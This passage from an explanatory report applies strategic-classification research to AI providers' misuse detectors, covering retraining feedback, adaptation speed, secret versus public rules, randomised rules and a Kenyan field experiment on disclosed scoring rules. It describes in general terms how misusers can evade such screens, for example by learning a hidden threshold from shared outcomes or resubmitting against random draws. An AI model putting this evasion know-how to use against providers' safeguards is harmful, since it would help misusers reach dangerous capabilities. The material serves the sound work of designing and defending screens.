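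The threshold of 8 is optimal here, but retraining moves away from it as soon as it gets there, and no stable point exists. The convergence condition doesn't rule this out, because its proof requires a smoothly curved loss and this one only counts right and wrong decisions. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues trace the weakness to the data used in retraining, which comes from the current detector and contains no information about how people would behave under the next one. They also cite Kabra and Patel, who found that retraining can settle far from the optimal point, or fail to settle, when people react in simple and realistic ways. A provider can avoid the cycle by keeping a record of what misusers did at lower thresholds and using it whenever the newest data seems to justify relaxing the rule.

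### The slower side leads

In the models so far, misusers react fully between one retraining and the next. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) instead lets both sides learn gradually, and shows that their relative speed decides which side leads.

If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find messages that get through it, so the filter's designer has to plan for their best response. This is the standard order of play, with the designer as leader and the spammers as followers. If the provider instead retrains the filter every couple of hours while spammers revise their messages once a week, a message tailored to the current filter may soon be of little use. Spammers do better to anticipate how the filter will react to their messages, so they become the leaders even though the provider adapts faster.

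In one real case, Uber drivers moved first and chose their move for the reaction it would cause in the pricing algorithm. Researchers observed groups of drivers logging off together so that the algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logging back on.

Zrnic and colleagues proved that if the gap in speed is large enough and both sides learn sensibly from their results, play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. They then asked which order each side prefers. Their linear regression example shows the mechanism. People want the highest possible predicted score and can shift their features by up to a fixed limit. If the limit is 2 and a feature's true effect is 1, their formulas give these results:

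| | Screener slower than the people it scores | Screener faster |
|---|---:|---:|
| How far people shift their features | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the screener puts on the features | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Increase in people's scores | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Screener's loss beyond unavoidable noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |

People shift as far as they can when the screener is slow, because the weight will not change in the meantime. If the screener is fast, a shift of more than 1 would make it cut the weight so much that their scores would rise by less than with a shift of 1. People therefore hold back, which keeps the features informative and leaves both sides better off.

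The same preference appears in logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that a case belongs to one of two classes. This version is closer to misuse screening because only people in the undesirable class manipulate their features. Zrnic and colleagues proved that neither side is ever worse off when the manipulators lead, and in simulations they found cases where both are strictly better off.

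### Would misusers hold back?

The result depends on how common the manipulators are. In one set of simulations, where people could shift their features by up to 2, both sides clearly preferred the manipulators to lead when manipulators made up 50% or 90% of the population, but the order made no difference when they made up 10%. With a limit of 1, the order made no difference at any of these proportions. Misusers usually make up far less than 10% of an AI provider's accounts, so the benefit of letting them lead could vanish unless the provider trains on data with a much higher share of misuse.

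Restraint also has to be collective. The model treats all manipulators as a single player, but in the table above any individual gains by shifting further than the others. If everyone else shifts by 1, the weight stays at 0.5, and a person who shifts by 2 raises their score by 1.0 instead of 0.5. If everyone does this, the weight falls to 0.2 and each gains only 0.4. The Uber drivers avoided this by coordinating. A reseller network that controls hundreds of accounts could do the same, since it loses its whole business if a trick becomes conspicuous, but unconnected criminals probably could not.

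Many misusers don't care what happens after the next retraining. Someone who needs a single piece of working malware succeeds once they have it, even if the provider blocks the method the next morning. The manipulators in the theoretical model, however, judge each choice by how well it works after the screener has reacted.

The two sides' interests may also be more opposed than in the regression examples. Zrnic and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, moving second is never worse, so both sides would want to be the faster one. Their theorem takes the manipulators' speed as given, and they leave open what happens when manipulators can choose it. If misusers could choose their speed, the two sides would probably race to adapt faster.

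Speed still helps the provider in such a race, for a simpler reason than the theorem's. Suppose misusers need 30 days to find a new trick and the provider blocks each one after a day. A trick then works for about one day in 31. If the provider instead needs 30 days and the misusers need one, the misusers are locked out for about one day in 31. Neither calculation assumes that either side holds back.

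### Change that would have come anyway

Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the detector. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes endogenous drift, which the deployed model causes, from exogenous drift, which would have happened without it. In a hospital, drift is endogenous if a new triage system changes when patients arrive, and exogenous if it comes from an ageing population.

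When an AI company releases a model that is better at finding security flaws, both developers and intruders will send it more code. The scores from the company's misuse detector will shift within days, even though nobody has learned anything about the detector. A company that mistakes this shift for evasion may tighten its rule against honest developers. The opposite mistake is to treat evasion as ordinary drift and retrain on the disguised cases as if they showed how misusers normally behave.

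Lee and Zrnic put both kinds of drift in one formula:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) × D(θ) + α_t × P_t

At time t, a share α_t of the data comes from a source P_t that ignores the detector, and the rest reacts to it. The convergence condition loosens to ε < μ / ((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share that ignores the detector in any period. In the scalar example with ε at 1.2, suppose half the data ignores the detector and would put the threshold at 2 on its own, so the rule becomes new θ = 2 + 0.6 × old θ. Starting from 0, the threshold moves to 2, 3.2, then 3.92, and eventually settles at 5, whereas before it grew without limit. Honest users who ignore the detector therefore make retraining more stable.

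Retraining helps less if misusers' own behaviour keeps changing. If the threshold that suits their behaviour rises by one point each period, the stable point rises by 1.25 points, and the retrained threshold ends up lagging it by about 3.1 points. Lee and Zrnic proved that the total excess loss from retraining is at most proportional to a constant plus the total distance the stable point has moved. Frequent model releases therefore make a detector worse even if misusers learn nothing.

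Their simulation, based on credit records for 30,000 people, shows the same contrast. One group adjusted its features to raise its credit score, and the other did not. When the second group stayed fixed, retraining did better the longer that group remained a large share of the data, but when it changed at random, retraining did better the sooner its share shrank.

To tell the two kinds of drift apart, a provider needs to measure its own influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two consecutive retrainings are enough in a simple setting. If the threshold moves from 0 to 2 to 3, the ratio of the second step to the first gives ε as 0.5, and the provider can go straight to the stable point of 4. But the calculation assumes that nothing else is changing. The paper shows that if a model release also moved the threshold between the two retrainings, the ratio would mix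 both effects and no longer identify the feedback.

Comparing two groups avoids this problem. One of Lee and Zrnic's algorithms runs two slightly different models at the same time and uses the difference between them to decide which way to adjust the model. They suggest that a provider could do this by splitting its population in half. The difference can also measure adaptation, because a new release affects both halves equally, while a reaction to the detector should differ between them. The comparison is less reliable if a misuser has accounts in both halves or shares results with someone in the other half.

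### What survives strong feedback

Hardt, who was also first author on *Strategic Classification*, asks what retraining does when the model's influence is too strong for the usual condition. He assumes that some part of the outcome, however small, doesn't depend on the deployed model, and calls that part the stable signal. His example is a video platform where viewers mostly watch what the platform displays prominently, but watch good videos somewhat longer.

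He proves that retraining still converges if the provider adds a large enough penalty on extreme predictions. With a penalty of size δ, the condition becomes |ε| < 1 + δ, which also covers the swings that misusers cause when they abandon a feature. In the scalar case with ε at 1.2, a penalty of 1 halves the threshold that each retraining would otherwise produce, so the thresholds start at 0, 1, 1.6 and 1.96 and converge to 2.5.

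The penalty distorts the size of the predictions but keeps their order. For a misuse detector, this would mean that the most suspicious accounts still rank highest, though the provider would have to set the threshold separately. The order holds only if the feedback is equally strong everywhere. Hardt shows that the distortion varies when the feedback is stronger for some kinds of cases than for others, and misusers have reason to concentrate on the features that are easiest to fake. The theorem also requires a stable signal that isn't zero. If a misuser can imitate an honest customer in every feature the provider measures, retraining won't separate them.

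No one has properly tested any of this theory on real deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a population reacted to a series of different models, and collecting one would be expensive and perhaps unethical. Researchers instead use invented populations, or real data with an invented reaction added. The standard setup also lets people react to the model's exact settings, which the survey considers unrealistic in most cases, and it doesn't specify how long they take to react. Drivers might adjust to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants might need years to learn how a lender's model works.

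### What slows a screener down

In the race with misusers, a provider's speed depends only on when it deploys an updated model, so a provider that retrains every night can still be slow. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) separates updating a model from deploying it, because only deployment changes how people behave. It compares deploying after every update with making many updates between deployments, and finds that either can work better, depending on how strongly people react.

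The harder constraint is usually the supply of labels, meaning confirmed verdicts on which cases were misuse. Many cases never get a label, and others get one late, for example when a fraud victim complains. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that nobody would need the classifier if there were a reliable automatic way to get the labels.

Suppose a provider confirms ten cases of a new trick each week, two weeks after they happen. It wants 30 examples before retraining, and needs a week to train and test. The new detector arrives six weeks after the trick first appears. If misusers change tricks every month, it will always arrive too late. Halving the time for training and testing would save half a week, whereas confirming cases on the day they happen would save two weeks. If only one confirmed case a week involved the new trick, collecting 30 would take 30 weeks.

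Letting the old detector label the new data saves work but slows the correction of its errors. Hardt analyzed language models that learn partly from their own output, and the same arithmetic applies to a detector. If 90% of the labels come from the previous detector and 10% from independent investigation, each retraining removes only 10% of the remaining error. Halving the error then takes seven retrainings if the provider trains only on the latest batch, and more than a thousand if it adds each batch to everything it has collected before.

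Data from the first days after a deployment can also mislead, because misusers may not have noticed the change yet. A detector will look better in its first week than it does later. Waiting until behaviour settles gives a more accurate measurement but makes the provider slower still. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when the data has to come from real deployments and people adapt slowly.

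Human review before a ban adds further delay. At five minutes each, reviewing the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 would have taken about 120,000 hours, or nearly 120 people working full time for the six months. A provider can act sooner by restricting a suspicious account immediately and banning it only after a person has reviewed it. Dropping review would speed up enforcement but remove one of the few sources of labels that don't come from the detector.

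## Theory: whether keeping the rule secret helps

A provider that can't update its screen faster than misusers adapt might try to slow them down by keeping the rule secret. Misusers then have to work out what the screen checks before they can respond well, and each failed attempt may use up an account or an identity document.

Secrecy can also let a provider be more lenient. In the example of ten misusers and 1,000 honest users, where access is worth $300 and each faked point costs $100, a public threshold has to be 8 to keep every misuser out. Suppose the provider instead uses a threshold of 5 and says only that it lies between 5 and 8. Misusers who want to be sure of acceptance would have to reach 8, which costs more than $300, so none of them tries. Honest users pass with their true scores. But if the real threshold leaks, six of the ten misusers get in, a risk that a public threshold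 of 8 avoids.

Hikri and Rosenfeld proved in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) that hiding a threshold within a known range has the same effect on cautious people as raising the cost of manipulation. If the range is 7 to 8 and the real threshold is 7, a cautious misuser aims for 8. With $300 to spend, they can then start at most two points below the real threshold instead of three, as if each point cost $150 instead of $100. Cautious honest users also spend money because of the uncertainty. Someone with a true score of 7.5 would spend $50 to reach 8, although they would have passed anyway.

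Some early work took the benefit of secrecy for granted. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, divided the screener's error under a public rule by its error under a secret one. They assumed that nobody games a secret rule, so the ratio could never fall below 1. The ratio measures the harm from gaming, but it can't show whether secrecy prevents gaming.

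### How outcomes reveal a rule

People try to game secret rules. In Germany, a platform collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau. Each decision a screener makes reveals a little about the rule. A yes-or-no outcome can at best halve the number of rules that remain possible, so identifying one rule among 1,000 takes about ten outcomes at minimum, and usually more, because many outcomes only confirm what people already expected.

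In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) simulated this process with data on credit card fraud. The screener used one fixed decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests on a person's features), and the people being screened knew only a list of trees it might be using. These people shared their results with each other, with 5% of the results reported wrongly, and updated their beliefs after each report. The secret tree was accurate at first, but within 100 shared results its accuracy had fallen to what it would have been if everyone had known the tree from the start.

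Misusers of an AI model don't have a list of candidate detectors, so they would probably need more than 100 outcomes. The simulated screener also never changed its rule. If misusers share 50 outcomes a day and a rule stops working after 100 outcomes, the provider has to replace it with a substantially different one every two days.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything but the key, a short secret that its users can easily change. A provider that followed Kerckhoffs's principle would design its misuse detector as if misusers had already read the code.

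The principle is a useful test of a design, but a detector has nothing quite like a key. A cipher key is random, so knowing what the messages are about doesn't help anyone guess it. A detector's settings have to follow real differences between misuse and honest use, so someone who knows a lot about misuse can roughly guess the settings.

Keys are also easier to replace than detectors. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, all equally good, whereas a provider has to replace a leaked detector with another accurate one. A nearly correct guess about a detector may be good enough to get through, but in a good cipher, a key that is wrong by a single bit produces gibberish, so an attacker can't tell that they were close.

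The most important difference is that an AI provider usually can't hide something from misusers without also hiding it from honest customers. The intended reader of a coded message has the key, but any secret a provider shared with its customers would also reach misusers, who can sign up as customers themselves.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, worked out what this costs the screener. In their model, the screener applies a rule, f, which it designed for people who know it. If the rule is secret, people estimate it from examples of past decisions and respond to their estimate, f̂. The price of opacity is the difference this makes to the screener's error rate:

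price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The first term is the share of decisions the screener gets wrong when people respond to their estimate of the rule, and the second is the share it gets wrong when they respond to the real rule. If the first is larger, the screener would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Keeping a rule secret can greatly increase classification errors even when people estimate the rule well. The disagreement set contains the features that the rule and the estimate classify differently. The enlargement set contains everyone who gets a different decision because they responded to the estimate instead of the actual rule. The enlargement set can be much larger than the disagreement set because people usually stop adjusting their features as soon as they think they will pass, so many of them can end up in the narrow gap between the estimate and the rule.

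In the example, a public threshold of 8 lets in all 1,000 honest users, provided that those below 8 raise their scores. Now suppose the provider hides the threshold and everyone believes it is 7.9. Only 20 honest users have true scores in the disagreement set, between 7.9 and 8, but the 580 with lower scores raise them to exactly 7.9 and also fail. The provider therefore refuses 600 honest users because of an error of a tenth of a point, and the price of opacity is about 0.59.

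| Threshold that people believe in (the real one is 8) | Honest users refused |
|---:|---:|
| 7 | 600 |
| 7.9 | 600 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 8.1 | 20 |
| 9 | 200 |

Guessing too high a threshold does less damage than guessing too low. Most people who guess too high pass with points to spare, and the only ones who lose access are those who wrongly conclude that the threshold is too hard to reach.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that everyone in the enlargement set would pass under the public rule and fails under the secret one. The reverse can't happen, because anyone who gets through by guessing could have got through at least as cheaply by knowing the rule. This gives the price a simple form, with both shares measured out of all users:

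price of opacity = share who are honest and in the enlargement set − share who are misusers and in it

Secrecy therefore adds an error each time it causes an honest user to fail the screen and removes one each time it causes a misuser to fail. If it causes more misusers than honest users to fail, the price of opacity is negative, meaning that secrecy reduces total errors. Ghalme and colleagues found such a case in simulated data drawn from two overlapping bell curves, where the price stayed well below zero no matter how many examples people had seen.

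The paper also shows that the price of opacity must be positive if the enlargement set contains more than twice as many people as the public rule gets wrong. Every misuser in the set is someone the public rule would have wrongly accepted, so a set that large must consist mostly of honest people.

The main experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending website, and simulated how applicants would change six features such as available credit. When applicants had seen only a few past decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. When each had seen 4,096, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points, because many applicants moved in the right direction but stopped just short of the threshold.

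Secrecy also favoured applicants who knew more people. Prosper had a social network, so the researchers could simulate what each applicant would learn from friends and friends of friends. In the simulation, one applicant would have got a loan with her real details, but she misjudged the rule because nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her details and lost the loan. In AI screening, an organised group of misusers could easily be better informed than an honest researcher working alone.

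A screener that hides its rule usually loses the ability to predict how people will respond, because it doesn't know exactly what they think the rule is. If it did, it could choose a rule to suit those beliefs.

### When people respond to old rules

People may also be wrong about a rule because it has changed, as when applicants aim for last year's admission cutoff. Shao and colleagues, who gave this example, analysed people who see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. The latest past rule has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. The number γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how long people's memories are. If it is close to 0, they respond almost entirely to the latest past rule.

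Suppose honest customers can present either document A or document B, and the provider has accepted only A for a long time. It discovers that misusers are forging A and silently switches to B. With γ at 0.9, the provider refuses the next seven honest customers because they still present A. After that, the new rule outweighs the old ones in people's memories. With γ at 0.99, the provider refuses 69 honest customers. If it had announced the switch, it would have refused none. The number of extra mistakes grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

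The other quantity in their results, k_in, is the largest number of different true feature sets that people can pass off as the same one, counting that one itself. For example, k_in is 4 if customers with three different kinds of record can all present a fourth kind. If the provider announces a rule that refuses all four, nobody has a reason to switch. A customer it wrongly refuses presents their true record, so the provider learns what to accept in future. If the rule is secret, all three kinds of customer may present the fourth record in the hope that it works. The provider then sees the same record every time and can't tell which kind of customer it got wrong.

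Shao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the screener's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) in some settings and by k_in in others. Their best algorithm keeps the increase to roughly the product of these two factors, and the number of candidate rules also limits its total mistakes. These bounds apply to screeners that don't choose rules at random, and they assume that one candidate rule is perfect.

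Outdated beliefs can also help the screener. In the document example, a misuser who keeps presenting a forged A after the silent switch is correctly refused. The extra mistakes in that example are all refusals of honest customers.

### Which misuse checks gain from secrecy

The case against secrecy therefore depends largely on honest people who have to change their features to pass. If honest people already pass and don't change their features, none of them is in the enlargement set, and the price of opacity can't be positive.

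The example with a threshold of 5 is one such case. If the threshold is public, six misusers get in. If it is secret and they think it is 4.9, they all fail. If they think it is 5.1, the same six use slightly more resources and still get in, and if they think it is 7, only two get in. Secrecy keeps a misuser out only if the misuser aims too low or gives up.

Keeping out six misusers among 1,010 people lowers the error rate by only 0.6 percentage points. But whether secrecy helps, like the choice of threshold, depends on how bad each kind of error is. If admitting one misuser is as bad as refusing 10,000 honest users, secrecy can be worthwhile even if it causes hundreds of honest people to be refused.

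None of these studies measured how much secrecy adds to the errors of a real misuse screen, but the way each check works suggests where secrecy would hurt. Honest people have to act to pass an identity check or join a trusted access programme such as OpenAI's Daybreak, so they need to know the requirements. Security researchers whose requests resemble an intruder's often have to rephrase them or explain the context, and they can't do that if they don't know that a classifier has intervened. Anthropic put researchers in this position when it silently switched some Fable 5 requests.

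Secrecy should do much less harm when a provider looks for accounts that share a hidden operator, or for a sudden change in behaviour that suggests a stolen API key. Few ordinary customers have to adjust anything to pass these checks, so hiding the exact signals mainly affects misusers. A classifier for biological weapons is a mixed case, because most customers never send a request close to its threshold, but a vaccine researcher might trigger it every day.

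### Disclosing part of the rule

A provider can also disclose only part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models a screener that releases a list of possible rules, which must include the real one. People discard any rule that isn't on the list and respond according to how likely they think each remaining rule is.

In one of their examples, people have scores spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those with at least 1.9 are qualified. People are willing to raise their scores by up to one point for certain acceptance, and by up to 0.1 points for an extra 10% chance of it. If the rule is public, the best threshold is 2. Everyone above 1 then raises their score to 2, and 45% of decisions are wrong. Now suppose the real threshold is still 2, but people know only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and they think 1.8 is 90% likely. Unqualified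 people who raise their scores stop at 1.8, because going on to 2 would take another 0.2 points for only an extra 10% chance. Qualified people need 0.1 points or less to reach 2, so they raise their scores to 2 and every decision is correct.

This perfect result depends on people being confidently wrong. Once a few of them fail with a score of 1.8 and tell others, beliefs will move towards 2 and the advantage will disappear.

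Cohen and colleagues also proved a more general result for thresholds on a single score. Whatever people initially believe about the threshold, keeping it fully secret never admits more unqualified people than publishing it, and publishing it refuses the fewest qualified people. Secrecy may not reduce the number of unqualified people admitted, for instance if the public threshold is too high for any of them to reach.

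Hikri and Rosenfeld considered people who adjust only if they can satisfy every rule on a list of possible rules. Their example is a firm that says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not which. Candidates who are good at both can pass either test, while those who are good at only one have to learn the other or risk failing. In one simulation, the best public rule was right 88.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with a list of two rules and 99.2% with three. A longer list also discourages qualified people, so it isn't always better. In most of their tests, the best amount of uncertainty was between full disclosure and complete secrecy.

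An AI provider could use the same idea by announcing that it may ask a business customer for any one of several records. An established firm has them all, but a front company would have to forge all of them to be safe. If the provider always asked for the same record, customers would soon learn which one. Geary and Gouk found in simulations that this kind of uncertainty also stops working once people can tell the possible rules apart. The provider can avoid this by choosing a record at random for each customer.

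### Public rules with a random draw

A random draw is the part of a screen most like a cipher key, because the provider can publish the odds and bad actors still learn nothing about the next draw from past results.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, showed that a random rule can be more accurate than any fixed one. Suppose the chance of acceptance rises by one third for each point of the score. A faked point then adds $100 (a third of $300) to a misuser's expected gain but also costs $100, so nobody gains by faking. The table shows the results for the example if honest users never fake.

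| Public rule | Misusers admitted | Honest users refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Threshold of 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Threshold of 8 | 0 | 600 |
| Chance rises from 0% at a score of 5 to 100% at 8 | 0 | 300 on average |
| Chance rises from 0% at a score of 3.5 to 100% at 6.5 | 0.75 on average | 75 on average |

As with a strict threshold, the provider has to commit to the odds even when nobody seems to be faking. Braverman and Garg proved that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the screener could do even better by quietly abandoning it once people have responded. The law may also forbid treating identical applicants differently. Braverman and Garg suggest that measuring people's features less precisely can have some of the same benefits, and that committing to not having information is easier than committing to ignore it.

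Geary and Gouk tested random rules on three real datasets with simulated gaming. For each decision, their screener picked at random between two decision trees, which were both accurate but could be gamed by different changes. A person who could satisfy only one tree had a 50% chance of success, which for some wasn't worth the effort. At the level of gaming difficulty where the random rule helped most, it raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on card fraud, 8 on consumer credit and 15 on house prices. It had little or no advantage when gaming was very easy or very hard. Using more than two trees added little.

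On the card fraud data, the random rule also kept its advantage after people had shared many outcomes, whereas the secret fixed tree did not. People learned which two trees the screener was using under the random rule, but not which one it would pick next.

If the screener is still learning which rule is right, hiding the draw gives it less control over how people respond, according to *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023). A screener that reveals the draw first can occasionally accept everyone to see their true features, though few AI providers could do this with live customers. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) used this idea to reduce mistakes in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*. With 1,000 candidate rules, one of them perfect, and 10,000 users, their bound is about 260 mistakes, ignoring constants, compared with up to 1,000 for trying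 the rules one by one. They also proved that over a long enough run, randomizing can't reduce mistakes below the known lower bound for screeners that don't randomize.

Random rules are weakest against people who can try again. Geary and Gouk's simulated people shared information, but they didn't resubmit until they succeeded. Suppose the rule is the one in the table that rises from 0% at a score of 5 to 100% at 8. A misuser with a true score of 4.75 could fake a 5.5 for $75, but the resulting one in six chance of access is worth only $50 on average, so the rule deters them. If they can submit the same fake ten times, with a new draw each time, they have an 84% chance of getting in at least once. That chance is worth about $250, so the rule no longer deters them. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found the same weakness in machine learning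 defences more generally and recommended avoiding randomness where possible.

The provider could make one draw per person and keep the result, so that trying again would give the same answer. But a misuser who opens a new account posing as someone else gets a new draw, so the protection depends on how well the provider can recognise the same person behind different accounts.

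## Field evidence: what people do when a scoring rule is disclosed

The estimates of secrecy's value so far come from simulations, in which researchers decide how people react to a rule. Real people may misread a rule, lose interest in it or find a way around it that nobody modelled. Few organisations will disclose a working rule just to see how much harm that does, so direct tests are rare. The most thorough one took place in Nairobi.

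### The experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) used a smartphone app to test disclosure on 1,557 adults. The researchers modelled the app on Kenya's digital lenders, which score loan applicants by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind at the time, and some borrowers had learned to game the scores. Bloomberg reported that a scam artist studied one lender's decisions for several months and then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person.

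The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's phone use. In the last part of the experiment, it offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings a week (about $10) if it classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers knew each person's income from a survey, so they could compare the payments with what each person should have received.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard scoring rule or to a robust one designed to withstand gaming, and also randomized whether to disclose the rule. Participants who weren't shown the rule learned only the target and the reward. Those who were shown it saw how much each call or text would add to or subtract from their payment, and could try out different amounts on a calculator. The researchers never gave a secret rule to anyone who had already seen a disclosed one for the same target.

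### What it costs to fake a feature

To build the robust rule, the researchers first had to measure manipulation costs. During the first 19 weeks, they often paid people through the app for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each call they received. They chose the behaviour and the amount at random, and in some weeks they asked for no change. Comparing these weeks showed how much a given payment changed each behaviour.

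The researchers assumed that faking n extra actions takes effort worth

½ × c × n²

where c is higher for features that are harder to fake. The first extra text is almost no trouble, and each further one is slightly more. A person who earns b for each action does best to stop after b/c extra actions. For texts sent, c is 0.035, so a payment of 1 cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week.

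| Behaviour | Estimated c (in cents) | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Calls were harder to manipulate than texts, and incoming calls were harder than outgoing ones, presumably because someone else has to make them. Texts received were almost as easy to manipulate as texts sent, perhaps because friends will send a few as a favor. Complicated features, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were harder to manipulate than simple counts.

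In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate how hard it is to manipulate each of 64 behaviours. The most resistant was the share of time a person spent within half a kilometre of the research centre. Average call length also hardly changed. The method pushes uncertain estimates upwards, so the highest values mean only that people responded very little to the money offered.

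People also differed in how easily they could fake. Someone at the 90th percentile of skill found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. This variation is the main reason faking makes a scoring rule less accurate.

### How the robust rule works

A standard regression chooses the weight on a feature by assuming that people will go on behaving as they did before. The robust version adds the faking that the weight itself will cause. For a single feature, the two methods minimise these quantities:

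standard: the average of (y − α − βx)²

robust: the average of (y − α − β(x + γβ/c))²

Here y is the payment that a person's true type deserves, x is their natural behaviour, β is the weight on the feature and α is a constant. γ is the person's skill at faking, which is 1 for an ordinary person and 2 for someone who finds faking twice as easy.

Suppose a rule pays $2 for each unit of a feature and c is 1. An ordinary person fakes two units and gains $4, while someone twice as skilled at it fakes four and gains $8. The rule can't correct for this $4 gap because it has no measure of each person's skill. If everyone gained $4, it could deduct $4 from every payment and lose no accuracy.

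Cutting the weight to $1 reduces their gains to $1 and $2, so the gap falls to $1. Halving the weight removes three quarters of the distortion but only half of the feature's honest contribution. This is why the robust rule often shrinks the weight on a feature that is easy to fake instead of dropping it. If c were 4 instead of 1, the gap would be only $1 even at the full weight, so there would be less reason to shrink the weight.

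The researchers compared the robust rule with excluding the features that are easiest to fake. In simulations based on their cost estimates, exclusion made rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because it removed useful information. Unlike the theoretical rule of Hardt and colleagues, which weights features by effort alone, the robust rule also depends on how well each feature predicts.

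The two rules for detecting high earners show the adjustment:

| Payment for each action, in cents | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The weight on calls hardly changes, but the weight on texts sent falls by almost three quarters. The robust rule also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to fake.

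The method can also put more weight on features that are easy to fake. It does this when the people the rule is meant to reward are better at faking, because faking is then a useful sign. In misuse screening, the best fakers are more likely to be misusers, which would be a reason to reduce the weight on those features further.

Few AI providers could run a 19-week experiment to measure how hard each behavior is to fake, so the researchers also asked 171 people, 13 of them experts, to guess. The guesses implied that a call was about 1.4 times as hard to fake as a text, but the ratio measured in the experiment was about 14. Even so, the researchers' model predicted that a rule for income built on the guesses would achieve about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement. For intelligence, the other target they tried, it predicted no improvement.

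### What disclosure did

Participants who knew only the target often guessed wrong about how to reach it. Across targets, 39% of their measured changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded. When participants could see the rule, 75% of the changes did, although most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The next table shows the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) between the payment each person received under a rule and the payment they should have received given their true type. It combines eight targets, including income, intelligence and marital status.

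| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier data, with no reward for faking | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Rule disclosed, as the model had predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23%. Switching from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust one would increase an organisation's error by 9.3%. The 2020 version of the paper estimated this second increase at about 8%, but combined only three targets. The 23% and 9.3% estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply ranges of roughly 11% to 35% and 1% to 18%, respectively.

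The 9.3% figure uses the secret standard rule as its baseline. The robust rule's own error was about 11% higher when it was disclosed than when it was secret. It therefore roughly halved the harm from disclosure but did not eliminate it.

However, on the earlier data, where nobody had a reason to fake, the robust rule's error was only about 2% higher than the standard rule's. In the secret condition it did slightly better than the standard rule, though that difference could be due to chance. A provider that expects its rule to leak one day would lose little accuracy by using a robust rule from the start.

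The model also predicted the robust rule's error after disclosure quite accurately, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. A provider with good cost estimates could therefore roughly predict the damage from a leak before it happened. The model was much less accurate for the standard rule, for which it predicted an error of $7.78. People gamed that rule far less effectively than the model predicted.

In the researchers' simulations, repeatedly retraining a standard rule was a poor substitute for the robust rule. The retrained rule came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then started to get worse. For the intelligence target, it eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

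### How far the Kenyan results carry over

Because the researchers assigned disclosure at random, they can attribute the increase in error to disclosure. It is less certain that the increase would be as large elsewhere. Björkegren and colleagues explain in the appendix that they chose targets partly because the standard and robust rules differed for them. Such targets tend to be more sensitive to gaming than randomly selected ones. For income alone, the gap between the two disclosed rules was $0.19 and not statistically significant.

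The rules were also weak predictors. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even without gaming, the income rule's error was only about 1% lower than the error from paying everyone the same amount. A misuse screen that detects 90% of misusers could lose much more accuracy to gaming.

Participants were openly invited to game the rule and faced no penalty for doing so, but they could earn only $10 and had less than a week for each attempt. Björkegren and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they ran focus groups on the best ways to change each feature and discussed the results with participants at enrollment, to imitate what people would learn over a longer time. A serious misuser of AI has more time and more to gain, but also risks a ban. The cost formula implies that ten times the payment would produce ten times the faking. The researchers found that responses were roughly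 proportional within the range they paid, but those payments were far below what access to a powerful model could be worth to a criminal.

The app also rewarded everyone for the same changes, so real high earners had as much reason to fake as anyone else. Most AI customers never try to influence a misuse screen. If only misusers respond, their faking won't add noise to honest customers' scores, but it will be concentrated in the accounts the provider wants to find.

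### Colombia's welfare score

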